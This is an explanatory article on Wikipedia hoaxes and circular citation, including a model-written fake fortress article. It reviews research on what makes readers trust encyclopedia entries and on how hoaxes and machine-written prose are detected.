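3. In February 2013 Alex created a separate biography of MacMasters, illustrated with a photo of himself edited to look Victorian. It began as a couple of sentences. He kept adding inventions, and when the media picked them up, he cited the media reports.
4. Anyone who followed those footnotes now found a real publication that really made the claim. Further writers relied on the article, which produced more publications to cite.

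After a few rounds, the claim seemed to have several independent sources, although all of them went back to the same joke. Circular citation is harder to catch than a fabricated reference or a failed verification because the source exists and supports the sentence, so an editor who looks it up will be reassured. To find the problem, the editor has to ask where the source got its information, and newspapers seldom give references for a claim like this.

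More than a dozen books and the Scottish government's Brand Scotland website eventually named MacMasters as the inventor. A primary school held a day of activities in his memory. He also appeared on the Bank of England's list of 989 eligible candidates for the £50 note, until the bank made further checks.

Some of this evidence that people believed the hoax is weaker than it sounds. The Bank of England's list came from public nominations, and Alex later said that many people had known about the hoax. In the MetaFilter thread *Alan MacMasters*, one commenter went through the BBC's examples and accused its article of "misleading without lying". Still, the books and the government website presented the claim as fact.

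The hoax ended because of its picture, after ten years in which its text and footnotes had not led anyone to nominate it for deletion. In July 2022 Adam, a 15-year-old in Kent, looked at the article after a teacher mentioned it and thought the photo had been edited. He posted his doubts on Reddit without realising that MacMasters himself was invented. Members of Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, shared the post, and Wikipedia editors nominated the article for deletion in less than 24 hours.

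Circular citation is so hard to detect that its prevalence is practically impossible to establish, according to Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*. Even people writing about hoaxes can start a circular citation by accident. The first version of Resident Mario's article gave the Seigenthaler hoax's lifespan as more than nine months, when it was about four. The wrong number came from Wikipedia's article on the hoax, where a vandal had inserted it a few months earlier.

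### A fortress written by a model

Amberlihisar was supposedly an Ottoman fortress in Trabzon, Turkey, built in 1466. A user created the article in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and it passed review at Articles for Creation. Editors did not discover that the fortress was fictional until December, according to Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup.

The group's founders told 404 Media (*The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, 2024) that it was the most "impressive" example of AI-generated content they had found. Neither they nor the project's page explains how it was identified. It was discovered in the month the group formed, so the most likely explanation is that people had started looking for machine-written articles, but that is a guess.

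A copy of the article survives on Wikipedia at *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Amberlihisar*. It has a fact box, sections on two sieges, the garrison and the restoration, and 22 references in English, Turkish and Russian. Ilyas Lebleu, one of the founders, told 404 Media that the citations referred to "completely nonexistent works", but Kazım Karabekir's memoir *İstiklal Harbimiz*, which the article cites, is a real book. Other references attach the names of real Ottoman historians, such as Jane Hathaway and Leslie Peirce, to doubtful titles. A reviewer who recognised the names could easily have found the reference list more convincing.

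The text has weaknesses that a careful reader could have caught:

- A Russian officer called "Captain Ivan Petrovich" praises the walls at length, but Petrovich is normally a patronymic, a middle name formed from the father's name, so he appears to have no surname.
- A footnote explains that "amber also means amber in Turkish".
- The construction section states that the fortress was built in 1466, then that the length of construction is unknown, then that it probably took several years.
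- The introduction recommends a visit, which is more suitable for a travel brochure than an encyclopedia.

None of these proves that a fortress is imaginary, and many genuine articles are worse written. The decisive check was whether the fortress or the books existed.

Amberlihisar lasted about eleven months, far less than the other hoaxes in the table. The others are famous because they lasted so long, so the comparison doesn't show that model-written hoaxes like it are easier to catch. In 2013 Resident Mario argued that convincing hoaxes were rare because they took "real intellectual effort", which most vandals would not make. Language models have reduced that effort, since they can write the accounts of invented sieges and format the footnotes.

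### Polish or obscurity?

Obscurity may help explain why polished hoaxes like Bicholim lasted, as well as Jar'Edo Wens. Kolbe reports that the Bicholim article had 150 to 250 views a month in 2012, or about five to eight a day. That is very few, though more than the median of three a day for hoaxes that lasted at least a week. Zhemao's articles were also polished, but they were about medieval Russia and written in a language that few specialists in the subject read.

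A hoax can last longer if it is both obscure and polished, because obscurity means fewer people see it and polish makes each of them less likely to expose it. If each visitor has the same chance *p* of exposing the hoax, its chance of surviving *n* visits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

According to an editor's comment under Kolbe's article, the Bicholim hoax had 120 or more views a month from January 2008, or at least 7,200 in five years. If each visitor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, its chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 1,300. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would have been about 49%. A crude hoax that each visitor has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing is about as likely to survive 70 visits. The real chances surely varied between visitors, and some views may have come from bots, but the calculation shows how a very polished hoax can be as likely to survive as a cruder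 one that few people read.

A few famous cases aren't enough to separate the two effects, mainly because they leave out the hoaxes that editors caught quickly. Three of the four human-written hoaxes in the table ended up polished. That would suggest no advantage from polish if three quarters of all hoaxes were that polished, but a large one if only one in a hundred were. Kumar and colleagues call such examples "cherry-picked" for this reason. Journalists also have good reason to choose an elaborate fake war over a dull fake village, which makes polish look more common among long-lived hoaxes than it is.

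A hoax can also become polished because it survived. The MacMasters biography started as a couple of sentences and gained most of its detail and references over the following years. Someone who saw only the final version might conclude that its references had protected it from the start, but it had already survived for a while before most of them were added.

Fame had mixed effects as well. It supplied the MacMasters article with sources, but it also brought the article into Adam's classroom.

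In at least one case, falsehoods survived in an article that was polished but not obscure. An editor called Legolas2186 wrote close to 100 good articles and several featured ones, including the article on the singer Madonna, which reached featured status in 2010. Other editors later found that Legolas2186 habitually falsified or invented quotations and sources, and the Madonna article lost its status in 2012, according to Kolbe. Madonna is so well known that a small readership cannot have protected the article. But these falsehoods were in an article about a real person, where most of the surrounding text was presumably true. To measure how polish affects the survival of a whole hoax article, researchers would have to compare polished and crude hoaxes with similar traffic, including those that editors caught on the first day.

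## Which features of an entry make readers trust it?

Famous hoaxes combine many features, but an experiment can separate them by showing different people the same text and changing only its name, references or layout. Kubiszewski, Noordewier and Costanza (2011), in *Perceived credibility of Internet encyclopedias*, did this with an article on climate change. Their 936 participants were students and academics, nearly all in the United States, and each read one of twelve versions. Some versions had a named author, a reference list, an award or sponsorship from ExxonMobil, an oil company with an obvious interest in the subject. The article appeared to come from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Wikipedia or the *Encyclopedia of Earth*, a smaller site where approved experts write and review the entries.

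Participants then rated the page on 18 seven-point scales. Ten of these ratings, including "reliable", "accurate" and "believable", tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into one credibility score. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores varied. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect.

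| Change to the page | Effect on credibility | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's name instead of *Britannica*'s | −0.38 | under 0.0001 |
| *Encyclopedia of Earth*'s name instead of *Britannica*'s | −0.25 | 0.002 |
| ExxonMobil as sponsor | −0.22 | 0.0008 |
| Award | +0.08 | 0.25 |
| Named author | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Reference list | +0.06 | 0.33 |

The encyclopedia's name and the sponsor affected readers' trust, while the author, award and references had no detectable effect. One possible explanation is that readers respond to names they already know. Kubiszewski and colleagues suggest that participants may have considered the author and award irrelevant because the page gave no affiliation for Robert Corell, a leading climate scientist, and the award came from the little-known Geoscience Information Society. The researchersTeam chose ExxonMobil as the sponsor because almost everyone would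 recognise it. Wikipedia articles don't display sponsors, so a company that plants a flattering entry about itself avoids the loss of trust that a named sponsor can cause.

Even the clear effects were small. Wikipedia's name lowered the "reliable" rating by about 0.7 points out of seven, and the five cues together explained only 4% of the variation in credibility scores.

A reference list may have made entries slightly more credible. Given the margin of error, it could have lowered credibility by as much as 0.06 standard deviations or raised it by as much as 0.19, which rules out an effect as large as that of Wikipedia's name. References did raise the "reliable" rating by 0.22 points (p = 0.02), but with so many scales and cues, a few results like this would appear by chance.

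Every version also kept its in-text links to other articles, which the researchers think readers may have mistaken for references. The experiment therefore compared a page with links and references to one with only links, and no participant saw a page without either.

### The name at the top of the page

Children also trust *Britannica* more. Flanagin and Metzger (2010), in *The Perceived Credibility of Online Encyclopedias Among Children*, surveyed 2,747 Americans aged 11 to 18. In one of several experiments in the survey, they put the same text under the name of *Britannica*, Wikipedia or Citizendium, an online encyclopedia that required contributors to use their real names and had experts review their work. Children found the text most believable as a *Britannica* entry and rated the other two about equally.

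In another experiment, the researchers moved genuine entries on global warming and homeopathy between the three sites. The text's real source made no difference on its own, but children believed the text less on Wikipedia's page than on either of the others. They gave text written by Wikipedia's volunteers its best ratings when it appeared under *Britannica*'s name. Flanagin and Metzger describe some of the children's scepticism as apparently "unwarranted".

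These experiments probably overstate the effect of the name alone, because each child also read a description of how the encyclopedia worked. For Wikipedia, they read that anyone could change the information at any time without giving a real name. The researchers left out the 41% of children who could not correctly identify how their encyclopedia chose its entries. The results therefore come from children who had just learned how Wikipedia works and remembered it. Someone who arrives from a search engine gets no such reminder.

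Flanagin and Metzger's 2011 study also included adults. Mothe and Sahut report in *How trust in Wikipedia evolves* that both age groups found the same information more credible when it appeared in *Britannica* than in Wikipedia, but the adults paid more attention to the content. They judged text taken from Wikipedia to be as credible as text taken from *Britannica* and more credible than text taken from Citizendium.

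*Making sense of credibility in complex information environments* (Flanagin, Winter and Metzger, 2018) tested encyclopedia entries on a representative sample of US internet users, who still considered expert-written entries the most credible. Giving both sides of an argument made an entry more credible only when it was said to be the joint work of experts and ordinary users. In the earlier survey, by contrast, children found balanced entries more believable in general. The evidence that a neutral tone makes readers trust an entry is therefore mixed.

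### Why did a later experiment find no difference?

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found no effect of a page's apparent source on readers' trust. They recruited 606 English speakers online and showed each four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two were introductions from Wikipedia articles, and two were written by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each participant saw all four texts in an imitation of ChatGPT, in an imitation of Wikipedia or as plain text.

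The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three settings. Participants considered the human and model-written texts about equally competent and trustworthy. They found the model's texts clearer, with an effect size of 0.26 (0.1 is usually considered small and 0.3 medium), and slightly more engaging (0.13). They also read the model's texts a little faster without making more mistakes on comprehension questions.

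The researchers conclude that people trust ChatGPT's text just as much even when they know where it came from. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because participants could judge a text's origin only from the look of the page, and half of the texts in the ChatGPT setting were actually from Wikipedia.

There are several possible reasons why the name mattered in the earlier experiments but the setting did not matter here:

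- **No *Britannica* version.** The earlier experiments mainly found an advantage for *Britannica*, which this one left out. In the climate experiment, the gap between Wikipedia and the *Encyclopedia of Earth* was only 0.13 standard deviations.
- **Safer subjects.** People may care more about the source when a subject is controversial, as climate change is. But Flanagin and Metzger's children preferred *Britannica* for entries on entertainment as well as news and health.
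- **High scores everywhere.** The texts were short and accurate, and people rated them highly in every setting. This could hide a small advantage for one setting, but a penalty for Wikipedia or ChatGPT would still have had plenty of room to show.
- **A better reputation.** Wikipedia had a lot of bad press before 2010, and people may have come to trust it since. That doesn't explain why ChatGPT, which was less than a year old, did just as well.

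The missing *Britannica* version seems the best explanation, and a smaller experiment supports it. In Lucassen's doctoral thesis, *Trust in Online Information* (University of Twente, 2013), 41 students read Wikipedia articles either in Wikipedia's layout or as Word documents with no sign of their source. Average trust was 4.82 out of 7 with Wikipedia's layout and 5.17 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Readers seem to trust an article more when it appears to come from *Britannica*, but to trust a Wikipedia article about as much as one with no stated source.

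The layout mattered only when students knew the subject and the article was poor. They then trusted the article less if they could see that it came from Wikipedia (4.13, against 5.02 for the Word version). Lucassen suggests that people use the source to settle their doubts when the cues on the page itself conflict.

The Wikipedia name doesn't make a hoax any more or less credible than a genuine article, because every article has the same logo and layout.

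### Content, surface and past experience

Lucassen and his supervisor, Jan Maarten Schraagen, developed a general account of how readers decide whether to trust a page. They call it the 3S-model, after the semantic, surface and source features of a text. Readers can use a feature only if they have the knowledge it requires:

- **Content (semantic features).** A reader who knows the subject can compare the article's claims with that knowledge.
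- **Surface.** A reader who doesn't know the subject can look at the article's length, writing, pictures and references. This takes general information skills, such as knowing that references are supposed to show where the facts came from.
- **Source.** A reader can also rely on past experience with Wikipedia and not evaluate the page at all.

Most people combine these, and how much they rely on each depends on what they know. Each judgement also adds to the reader's experience of the source, so someone who believes a hoax and never finds out will presumably remember it as a good experience with Wikipedia.

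To test the model, the researchers planted errors in Dutch Wikipedia articles about car engines and showed one article to each of 657 people. They counted 317 of these people as experts because they worked in the car industry or had cars as a hobby. Each person saw either an original article or one with errors in a quarter of its concepts, half of them, or half of them plus the opening definition. One altered article said that V-shaped engines suit vehicles with plenty of room, when their advantage is that they take up less space.

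As the model predicts, the share of experts who trusted the article fell with each increase in errors, from 82% for the original to 79%, 71% and 65%. This fall only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). Novices' trust showed no such pattern and stayed between 60% and 73%, with slightly more of them trusting the version with the most errors (73%) than the original (70%).

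Of the 657 participants, 520 gave a reason for their answer. The researchers sorted these by the main feature each person mentioned.

| Main reason | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 38% | 7% |
| Surface | 33% | 48% |
| Source | 25% | 34% |
| Other | 4% | 12% |

Even most of the experts gave a reason other than content. This helps explain why nearly two thirds of them trusted an article with errors in half its concepts. They may also have skimmed it, recognised a few correct facts and assumed the rest was right. Some were probably enthusiasts who knew a lot about cars but little about engine design. People who mentioned Wikipedia itself gave it about equally often as a reason for trust and for distrust.

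Real hoaxes are likely to face even fewer expert readers. Nobody can be an expert on a canal strike that never happened, so readers can detect the hoax from its content only if it conflicts with something else they know, such as the founding date of the Maratha Empire in the Bicholim case. Other readers have to judge by the source, which is the same for every article, and by the presentation, which a language model can do well.

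Education changes which surface features people notice. In *Topic Familiarity and Information Skills in Online Credibility Evaluation*, Lucassen, Muilwijk and colleagues (2013) asked 40 students to think aloud while judging ten Wikipedia articles each. When the students knew the subject, 47% of their remarks were about content, compared with 31% when they did not. References accounted for 33% of remarks by doctoral students and 28% by undergraduates, but under 1% by school pupils aged about 14. One pupil said that without any knowledge of a subject "it is tempting to believe the information is correct".

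Lucassen and colleagues also conclude that article quality affected the trust of university students but not of school pupils, though their figures don't really support this. Pupils gave good articles an average of 5.69 out of 7 and poor ones 4.74, a bigger gap than the doctoral students' 5.37 and 4.84. The pupils' gap was not statistically significant because there were only 13 of them and their ratings varied widely, but that doesn't show that quality had no effect on them.

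Readers who have learned to look for references are better at recognising a poor article, but invented references may also reassure them more easily. References, real or invented, have no effect on readers who never look at them.

### Footnotes that nobody reads

People who care about references don't necessarily read them. In another experiment in the thesis, Lucassen and his colleagues asked 23 students to judge the credibility of four Wikipedia articles, after replacing the references in two of them with references from unrelated articles. An article on comets, for example, could have references about the Pope.

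Afterwards, 17 of the 23 said they had paid attention to the references, but only 6 had noticed that some had nothing to do with the subject. The researchers call this "reference blindness".

Average trust still fell from 5.72 out of 7 with the proper references to 4.80 with the irrelevant ones. If only the six students who noticed had changed their ratings, they would have had to lower them by about 3.5 points on average (0.92 × 23 ÷ 6), which is possible but extreme. Other students may have sensed that something was wrong without identifying it.

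The order of the articles could also explain some of the fall. Every student saw the two articles with proper references first and the two with irrelevant references last, so students who grew tired or more suspicious would have produced a similar result.

The number of references had a smaller effect. Average trust was 5.46 with about 25 references and 5.07 with about five. The number of references seemed to matter most to students who generally trusted Wikipedia, while the relevance of the references seemed to matter most to those who did not. Each group had only about a dozen students, so this evidence is weak. If the pattern holds, a long list of invented references would be most effective on readers who already trust Wikipedia.

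People follow footnotes even less in ordinary reading. For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi and colleagues logged a month of clicks from English Wikipedia articles to their cited sources. Only about one page view in 300 led to a click (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that people often follow a reference to find information the article lacks, not to check what it says.

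At that rate, someone would follow a reference about once every 100 days in a hoax with three views a day, the median for hoaxes that lasted at least a week. This is a rough estimate, because readers may click references in hoaxes more or less often than in the average article. Many fabricated references are also to printed books, with no link to follow.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a commercial chatbot's answers more when citations were included, even random ones. Participants saw answers with no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or random.

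People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, but they chose whether to check, so some may have checked because they already doubted the answers.

This seems to conflict with the climate experiment, where a reference list made no clear difference. Perhaps citations matter more in a chatbot's answer because it has few other signs of reliability, while the climate article had an encyclopedia's name and links throughout its text. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of text directly. The way each experiment measured trust may also have contributed to the difference in results.

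### From a questionnaire to ordinary reading

All the trust figures above are ratings that researchers asked people to give. Using them to predict who will believe a fabricated entry requires several assumptions.

Readers can apparently consider a source less reliable and still believe its article almost as much. In the climate experiment, naming Wikipedia rather than *Britannica* as the source lowered the "reliable" rating by 0.73 points but the "believable" rating by only 0.18, a drop small enough to be chance.

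Young people in France have a similarly divided attitude. Mothe and Sahut surveyed 841 people aged 11 to 25 and found that their trust in Wikipedia depended on their level of education and on what they needed the information for. The researchers suggest that for schoolwork, Wikipedia's poor reputation among teachers conflicts with students' own mostly good experience of it. Students may therefore express caution about Wikipedia in a questionnaire and still use it.

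The texts were also mostly true. Only the experiment on car engines used articles with planted errors, and none of these encyclopedia experiments used an entry about something that does not exist. The findings therefore apply more directly to hoax facts and unintended fabrications in articles on real subjects than to whole hoax articles, where a reader might become suspicious after finding no other trace of the subject.

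Taking part in a study can make people more careful than usual. The students with the irrelevant references were told to judge credibility, and most still missed the problem, so casual readers would probably miss it even more often. The engine experiment was closer to normal reading, because participants knew only that the researchers would ask for their opinion. But they saw a picture of the page and could not click its links, whereas a doubtful reader at home could follow a footnote or search for the subject.

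Readers probably check an entry more carefully when a mistake would matter more to them. Lucassen draws on a theory by the communication researcher Miriam Metzger, in which people evaluate a page carefully only if they are able to and are worried about the consequences of being wrong. Someone choosing a medicine has much more reason to check than someone who wants to know who invented the toaster.

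Time could also weaken the effect of the source. In a 1951 experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (discussed by Lucassen and by Huschens and colleagues), people at first trusted a message more if it came from a credible source. After a few weeks the difference had disappeared, apparently because people had forgotten the source. Nobody has tested this with fabricated encyclopedia entries, but such forgetting would help a false claim spread. A writer might remember the false claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster but forget having read it on Wikipedia.

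## Can people tell a fabricated entry from a real one by reading it?

People do only a little better than guessing. In a 2016 study, Kumar and colleagues showed participants a hoax article next to a genuine one and asked which was the hoax. The participants chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers wanted to know what casual readers would believe. Patrollers can search the web, follow references and look up an article's author, but most readers probably do none of this. Participants therefore had to decide from the two articles alone.

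### How the experiment worked

1. The researchers picked 64 hoaxes that had passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.
2. They chose 64 genuine articles created on the same days. As a group, these closely resembled the hoaxes in length, formatting and density of links, and in their numbers of sections, images and references.
3. They combined each hoax with five different genuine articles, which made 320 pairs.
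4. Ten people judged each pair. The researchers recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them not to search the web.

Paid raters may click at random to finish quickly, so every batch of three pairs included an easy one, in which the genuine article was about a country. Raters who got it wrong lost their pay. The researchers also threw out all answers from anyone who failed more than a quarter of these checks, leaving 2,942 of 3,200. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low score.

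The 66% counts every answer equally. Counting every rater equally gives 63%, which suggests that people who judged more pairs did slightly better.

Some articles fooled most of the raters:

| Article | What it was | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| TV5 (Malaysia) | Hoax | 33% |
| Tom Prescillo | Hoax | 34% |
| Breast Touching Festival of China | Hoax | 88% |
| Mama Mo Yeah | Hoax | 96% |
| Țițeica | Genuine | 29% |
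| DXMM | Genuine | 31% |
| Better Made Potato Chips Inc. | Genuine | 36% |
| USS Charles P. Crawford | Genuine | 96% |

Each percentage comes from about 46 answers, so the lowest ones are too far below 50% to be due to chance. About two thirds of the raters who saw the TV5 hoax thought the article beside it was the fake. With more raters, the majority would have been even more likely to choose the wrong article.

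According to Kumar and colleagues, the hoaxes that were hardest to spot were often elaborate biographies of invented people, while the easy ones often had titles that gave them away. Raters also misjudged genuine articles because of their titles, and many of the least believed had titles that sounded like jokes. DXMM is a real radio station in the Philippines, but its article was very short, had no links or sections, and called the station "the fruit of missions".

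### What made raters suspicious

To find out what raters relied on, the researchers compared the article each rater suspected with the actual hoax. Suppose a 300-word hoax is paired with a 200-word genuine article. A rater who picks the wrong one has suspected the article that is 100 words shorter. If this happens across many pairs, raters are treating shortness as a sign of a hoax when it isn't one.

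The researchers found that raters tended to suspect shorter articles, although the hoaxes tended to be slightly longer than the genuine articles. Raters also suspected articles with few links for their length and, to a lesser extent, those with little formatting.

The same features separated hoaxes that were easy to spot from those that were hard to spot. When the researchers ranked the hoaxes by how often people spotted them, the median length in the hardest third was about 2.7 times that in the easiest third. The hard ones also had more links and formatting.

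Readers have some reason to suspect a sparsely linked article on Wikipedia as a whole. In the study's wider sample, hoaxes that had lasted at least a month had a median of 5 links per 100 words, against 7 for genuine articles, though the experiment's matching removed most of that difference. Suspecting short articles makes less sense, because the long-lived hoaxes had a median of 134 words and genuine articles only 71.

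Wikipedia's editors may have a similar bias. Genuine articles they wrongly flagged as hoaxes had a median of 3 links, compared with 12 for other genuine articles and 11 for the long-lived hoaxes. But newcomers wrote many of the wrongly flagged articles, which gave editors another reason for suspicion.

### How much can reading alone reveal?

Kumar and colleagues also ran their hoax classifier on the same pairs. Using only appearance features, such as length and number of links, it scored 47%, about the same as guessing. The pairs had been matched to make appearance uninformative, so the result doesn't mean that appearance is useless for finding hoaxes in general.

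The raters can't have reached 66% accuracy by counting words and links, so they must have noticed something in what the articles said or how they were written. In some cases, an absurd title would have been enough to identify a fabricated entry. The raters' preference for long, well-linked articles probably led them to some wrong answers.

The classifier scored 86% using all its features, including the author's editing history and earlier mentions of the subject. The raters had none of that information, and the classifier did not consider the text's meaning, so the 20-point gap doesn't show that software is better than people at reading.

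Every hoax in the experiment had already survived for a month, which made the task harder than ordinary reading. But it was also much easier in another way, because raters knew that exactly one of the two articles was a hoax. A reader on Wikipedia sees a single article and usually has no reason to doubt it.

Choosing correctly in 66% of pairs is equivalent to an AUC of about 66%. If readers' suspicion of hoaxes and of genuine articles follows bell curves of equal width, then as a rough estimate, a reader who wrongly suspects 5% of genuine articles will catch only about 14% of hoaxes. Among 10,000 articles with 100 hoaxes, this reader would suspect 14 hoaxes and 495 genuine articles, so only about 3% of the suspected articles would be hoaxes.

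All these hoaxes also predate modern language models, which can easily produce the length and formatting that reassured the raters. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with model-written hoaxes, but many researchers have studied the related question of whether people can tell that a model wrote a text.

### Do people recognise model-written prose?

Most people do little better than guessing when they judge whether AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, summarises earlier work in which 4,600 people judged whether a model had written self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

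Some people do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with machine-written versions under the same titles. The first test had 60 articles:

| Readers | Machine-written articles flagged | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four who did not use language models for writing | 57% | about 52% |
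| Five who often did | 93% | 3% |

The four non-users' accuracy was little different from guessing, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The five frequent users went on to judge 240 more articles. Some of these came from a newer model that the researchers had told to avoid the clues the five relied on. The five users' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

The researchers chose the first of the five because of a nearly perfect score, which could have been luck. They then recruited the other four for their similar experience. All four did well, so experience probably helps, though five people are a small sample.

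The majority vote also hid some bad individual results. One of the five readers caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of those o1-pro wrote while avoiding the known clues to AI writing. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another reader wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one test. A single reviewer can approve a new article on Wikipedia, so the individual scores are a better guide to detection there than the majority vote.

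Encyclopedia entries would probably be harder to judge as well. The frequent users mentioned word choice in 53% of their explanations, originality in 24% and the sound of quotations in 22%, but an encyclopedia entry isn't supposed to be original and has few quotations. The non-users tended to treat a neutral tone as a sign of a machine, which would lead them to suspect almost every good Wikipedia article.

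*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that 1,054 people could not tell human-written news texts from machine-written ones. This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, which leaves roughly 46 of the 2,318 judgements for human-written ones. The models were also old, with GPT-4o the newest. The paper's figures conflict too, since it reports 2,318 judgements but also says that everyone judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270.

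Loth and colleagues found that people became less accurate after judging about 30 texts, when they started calling more of them fake. If the same happens on Wikipedia, a tired reviewer near the end of a long queue would wrongly suspect more genuine articles.

In the other test, 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, about half of them after a warning that software would scan for AI text. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, then asked 251 judges to pick the human-written text from pairs, without telling them that both writers had used a chatbot. The judges picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured. Judges may have sensed extra human effort, but with only 21 writers, a few good writers in the warned group could also explain the result.

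### Telltale phrases keep changing

*Signs of AI writing*, an advice page on Wikipedia, lists clues that volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup have noticed. The volunteers attribute many of these clues to a model's tendency to choose likely wording, which often leads it to replace unusual facts with praise that would suit almost anyone. In their example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry".

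The page also gives the words that models overused in each period. This table has a selection:

| Period | Typical model | Overused words and habits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | "delve", "tapestry", "testament", "intricate" |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | "align with", "fostering", "showcasing", "vibrant" |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | "highlighting", "enhance", stress on how much media coverage a subject has had |
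| Since mid-2026 | GPT-6 | "quietly", "steady", "dependable", "clearer", short sentences |

The page now lists the em dash, the best-known sign, as a historical indicator. For The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026), journalists had four chatbots write versions of the magazine's articles and compared them with the originals. According to the advice page, only Claude used more em dashes than professional writers. Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later, uses them 99% less often, according to Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026).

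Well-known signs of AI writing can now mislead readers. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), an analysis from the marketing agency Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used these signs 29% less often than human writers did, so a reader who relied on them would suspect people more often than the model. Astra has new habits, such as explaining what something is not, which it does 12 times as often as human writers.

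The advice page cites Graphite's work for the claim that model output is not becoming more like human writing. Graphite's later update contradicts this for at least one model. By its measure, Claude Opus 5.5's word choice is 19% closer to human writing than Opus 5's, according to Franzen. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people do. It did not ask the models to avoid these patterns, so someone trying to escape detection could probably remove some of them.

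A difference that is clear across thousands of articles may not help a reader judge a single article. Suppose a model wrote one in 20 new articles, and a reader notices a rare phrase that is twice as common in machine-written text. The chance that a model wrote this article rises only from 5% to about 10%. The volunteers also warn that one or two overused words may be a coincidence, while many together are much stronger evidence.

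They list several signs that don't work, including perfect grammar, formal prose and missing sources. Over 570,000 Wikipedia articles carry a tag for unsourced statements, and most are older than language models. In October 2026 the most common signs in new text included Markdown, a formatting code that chatbots use and Wikipedia doesn't, and machine-written edit summaries. Readers see these summaries only if they open an article's history.

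### "A model wrote this" and "this is false"

Recognising a model's style is different from recognising a falsehood, though people often conflate the two. Russell and colleagues did not check whether their articles were accurate, because their readers seldom used accuracy as a clue to authorship. Loth and colleagues asked about origin and truth on separate scales because a machine-written summary of a true story is not misinformation.

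Someone who could recognise model-written prose perfectly would still have missed the Jar'Edo Wens and Bicholim conflict hoaxes, because people wrote both. That person would also flag accurate machine translations. In a made-up example, a model wrote 100 of 1,000 new articles, and 20 of its articles contain fabrications, as do 9 of the 900 written by people. If every machine-written article were flagged, that would catch 20 of the 29 articles with fabrications, along with 80 that have none. Style can therefore be a good reason to check an article, but it isn't enough to call the article false.

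An August 2025 edit about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide added a sentence that mentioned coverage by ABC News, "underscoring its role as a well-known late-night venue". "Underscoring" is on the volunteers' list, so the wording could make an editor suspicious, but the editor would have to search for the reference to find out that it didn't exist.

In an October 2026 interview reported by 林, Lebleu of WikiProject AI Cleanup said volunteers now check whether sources support a claim, as well as looking for stock phrases. According to the advice page, editors should not treat the signs themselves as the problem to fix. Changing "underscoring its role as" to "which is" would have made the sentence sound more human, but the reference would still have been fake.

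## Which signals outside the text separate hoaxes from real entries?

A reader who sees only an article can't tell who wrote it or whether other articles had already mentioned its subject. Kumar and colleagues used both kinds of information in their 2016 study to compare four groups of Wikipedia articles. The 301 lasting hoaxes had passed patrol, stayed up for at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. Patrollers caught the failed hoaxes on arrival. The wrongly flagged articles had carried a hoax warning until editors decided they were genuine, and the genuine articles had never carried one.

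For each lasting hoax, the researchers picked an article dating from the same day from each of the other groups. The hoaxes span more than seven years, so without this step, changes in Wikipedia's practices over that time could have looked like differences between the groups.

| | Lasting hoaxes | Failed hoaxes | Wrongly flagged | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of plain text (median) | 134 | 105 | 81 | 71 |
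| Plain text as a share of the page's source (mean) | 71% | 92% | 81% | 58% |
| Links to other articles (median) | 11 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Links to other articles per 100 words (median) | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Links to outside websites per 100 words (mean) | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Title already mentioned in another article | 40% | 20% | about 60% | about 60% |
| Created within an hour of the account | 25% | 60% | 25% | about 3% |

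The first five rows are appearance features, which a reader can see. Plain text is what remains of a page's source after removing the code for links, fact boxes, images and footnotes, so a page with a high share of it has little formatting.

A typical failed hoax was about a hundred words long and had no links. Lasting hoaxes looked much more like Wikipedia articles. They had almost as many links as genuine articles but were nearly twice as long.

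The wrongly flagged articles had less formatting and fewer links than the lasting hoaxes. Appearance may therefore be a better sign of how well an author knows Wikipedia's conventions than of whether the subject exists.

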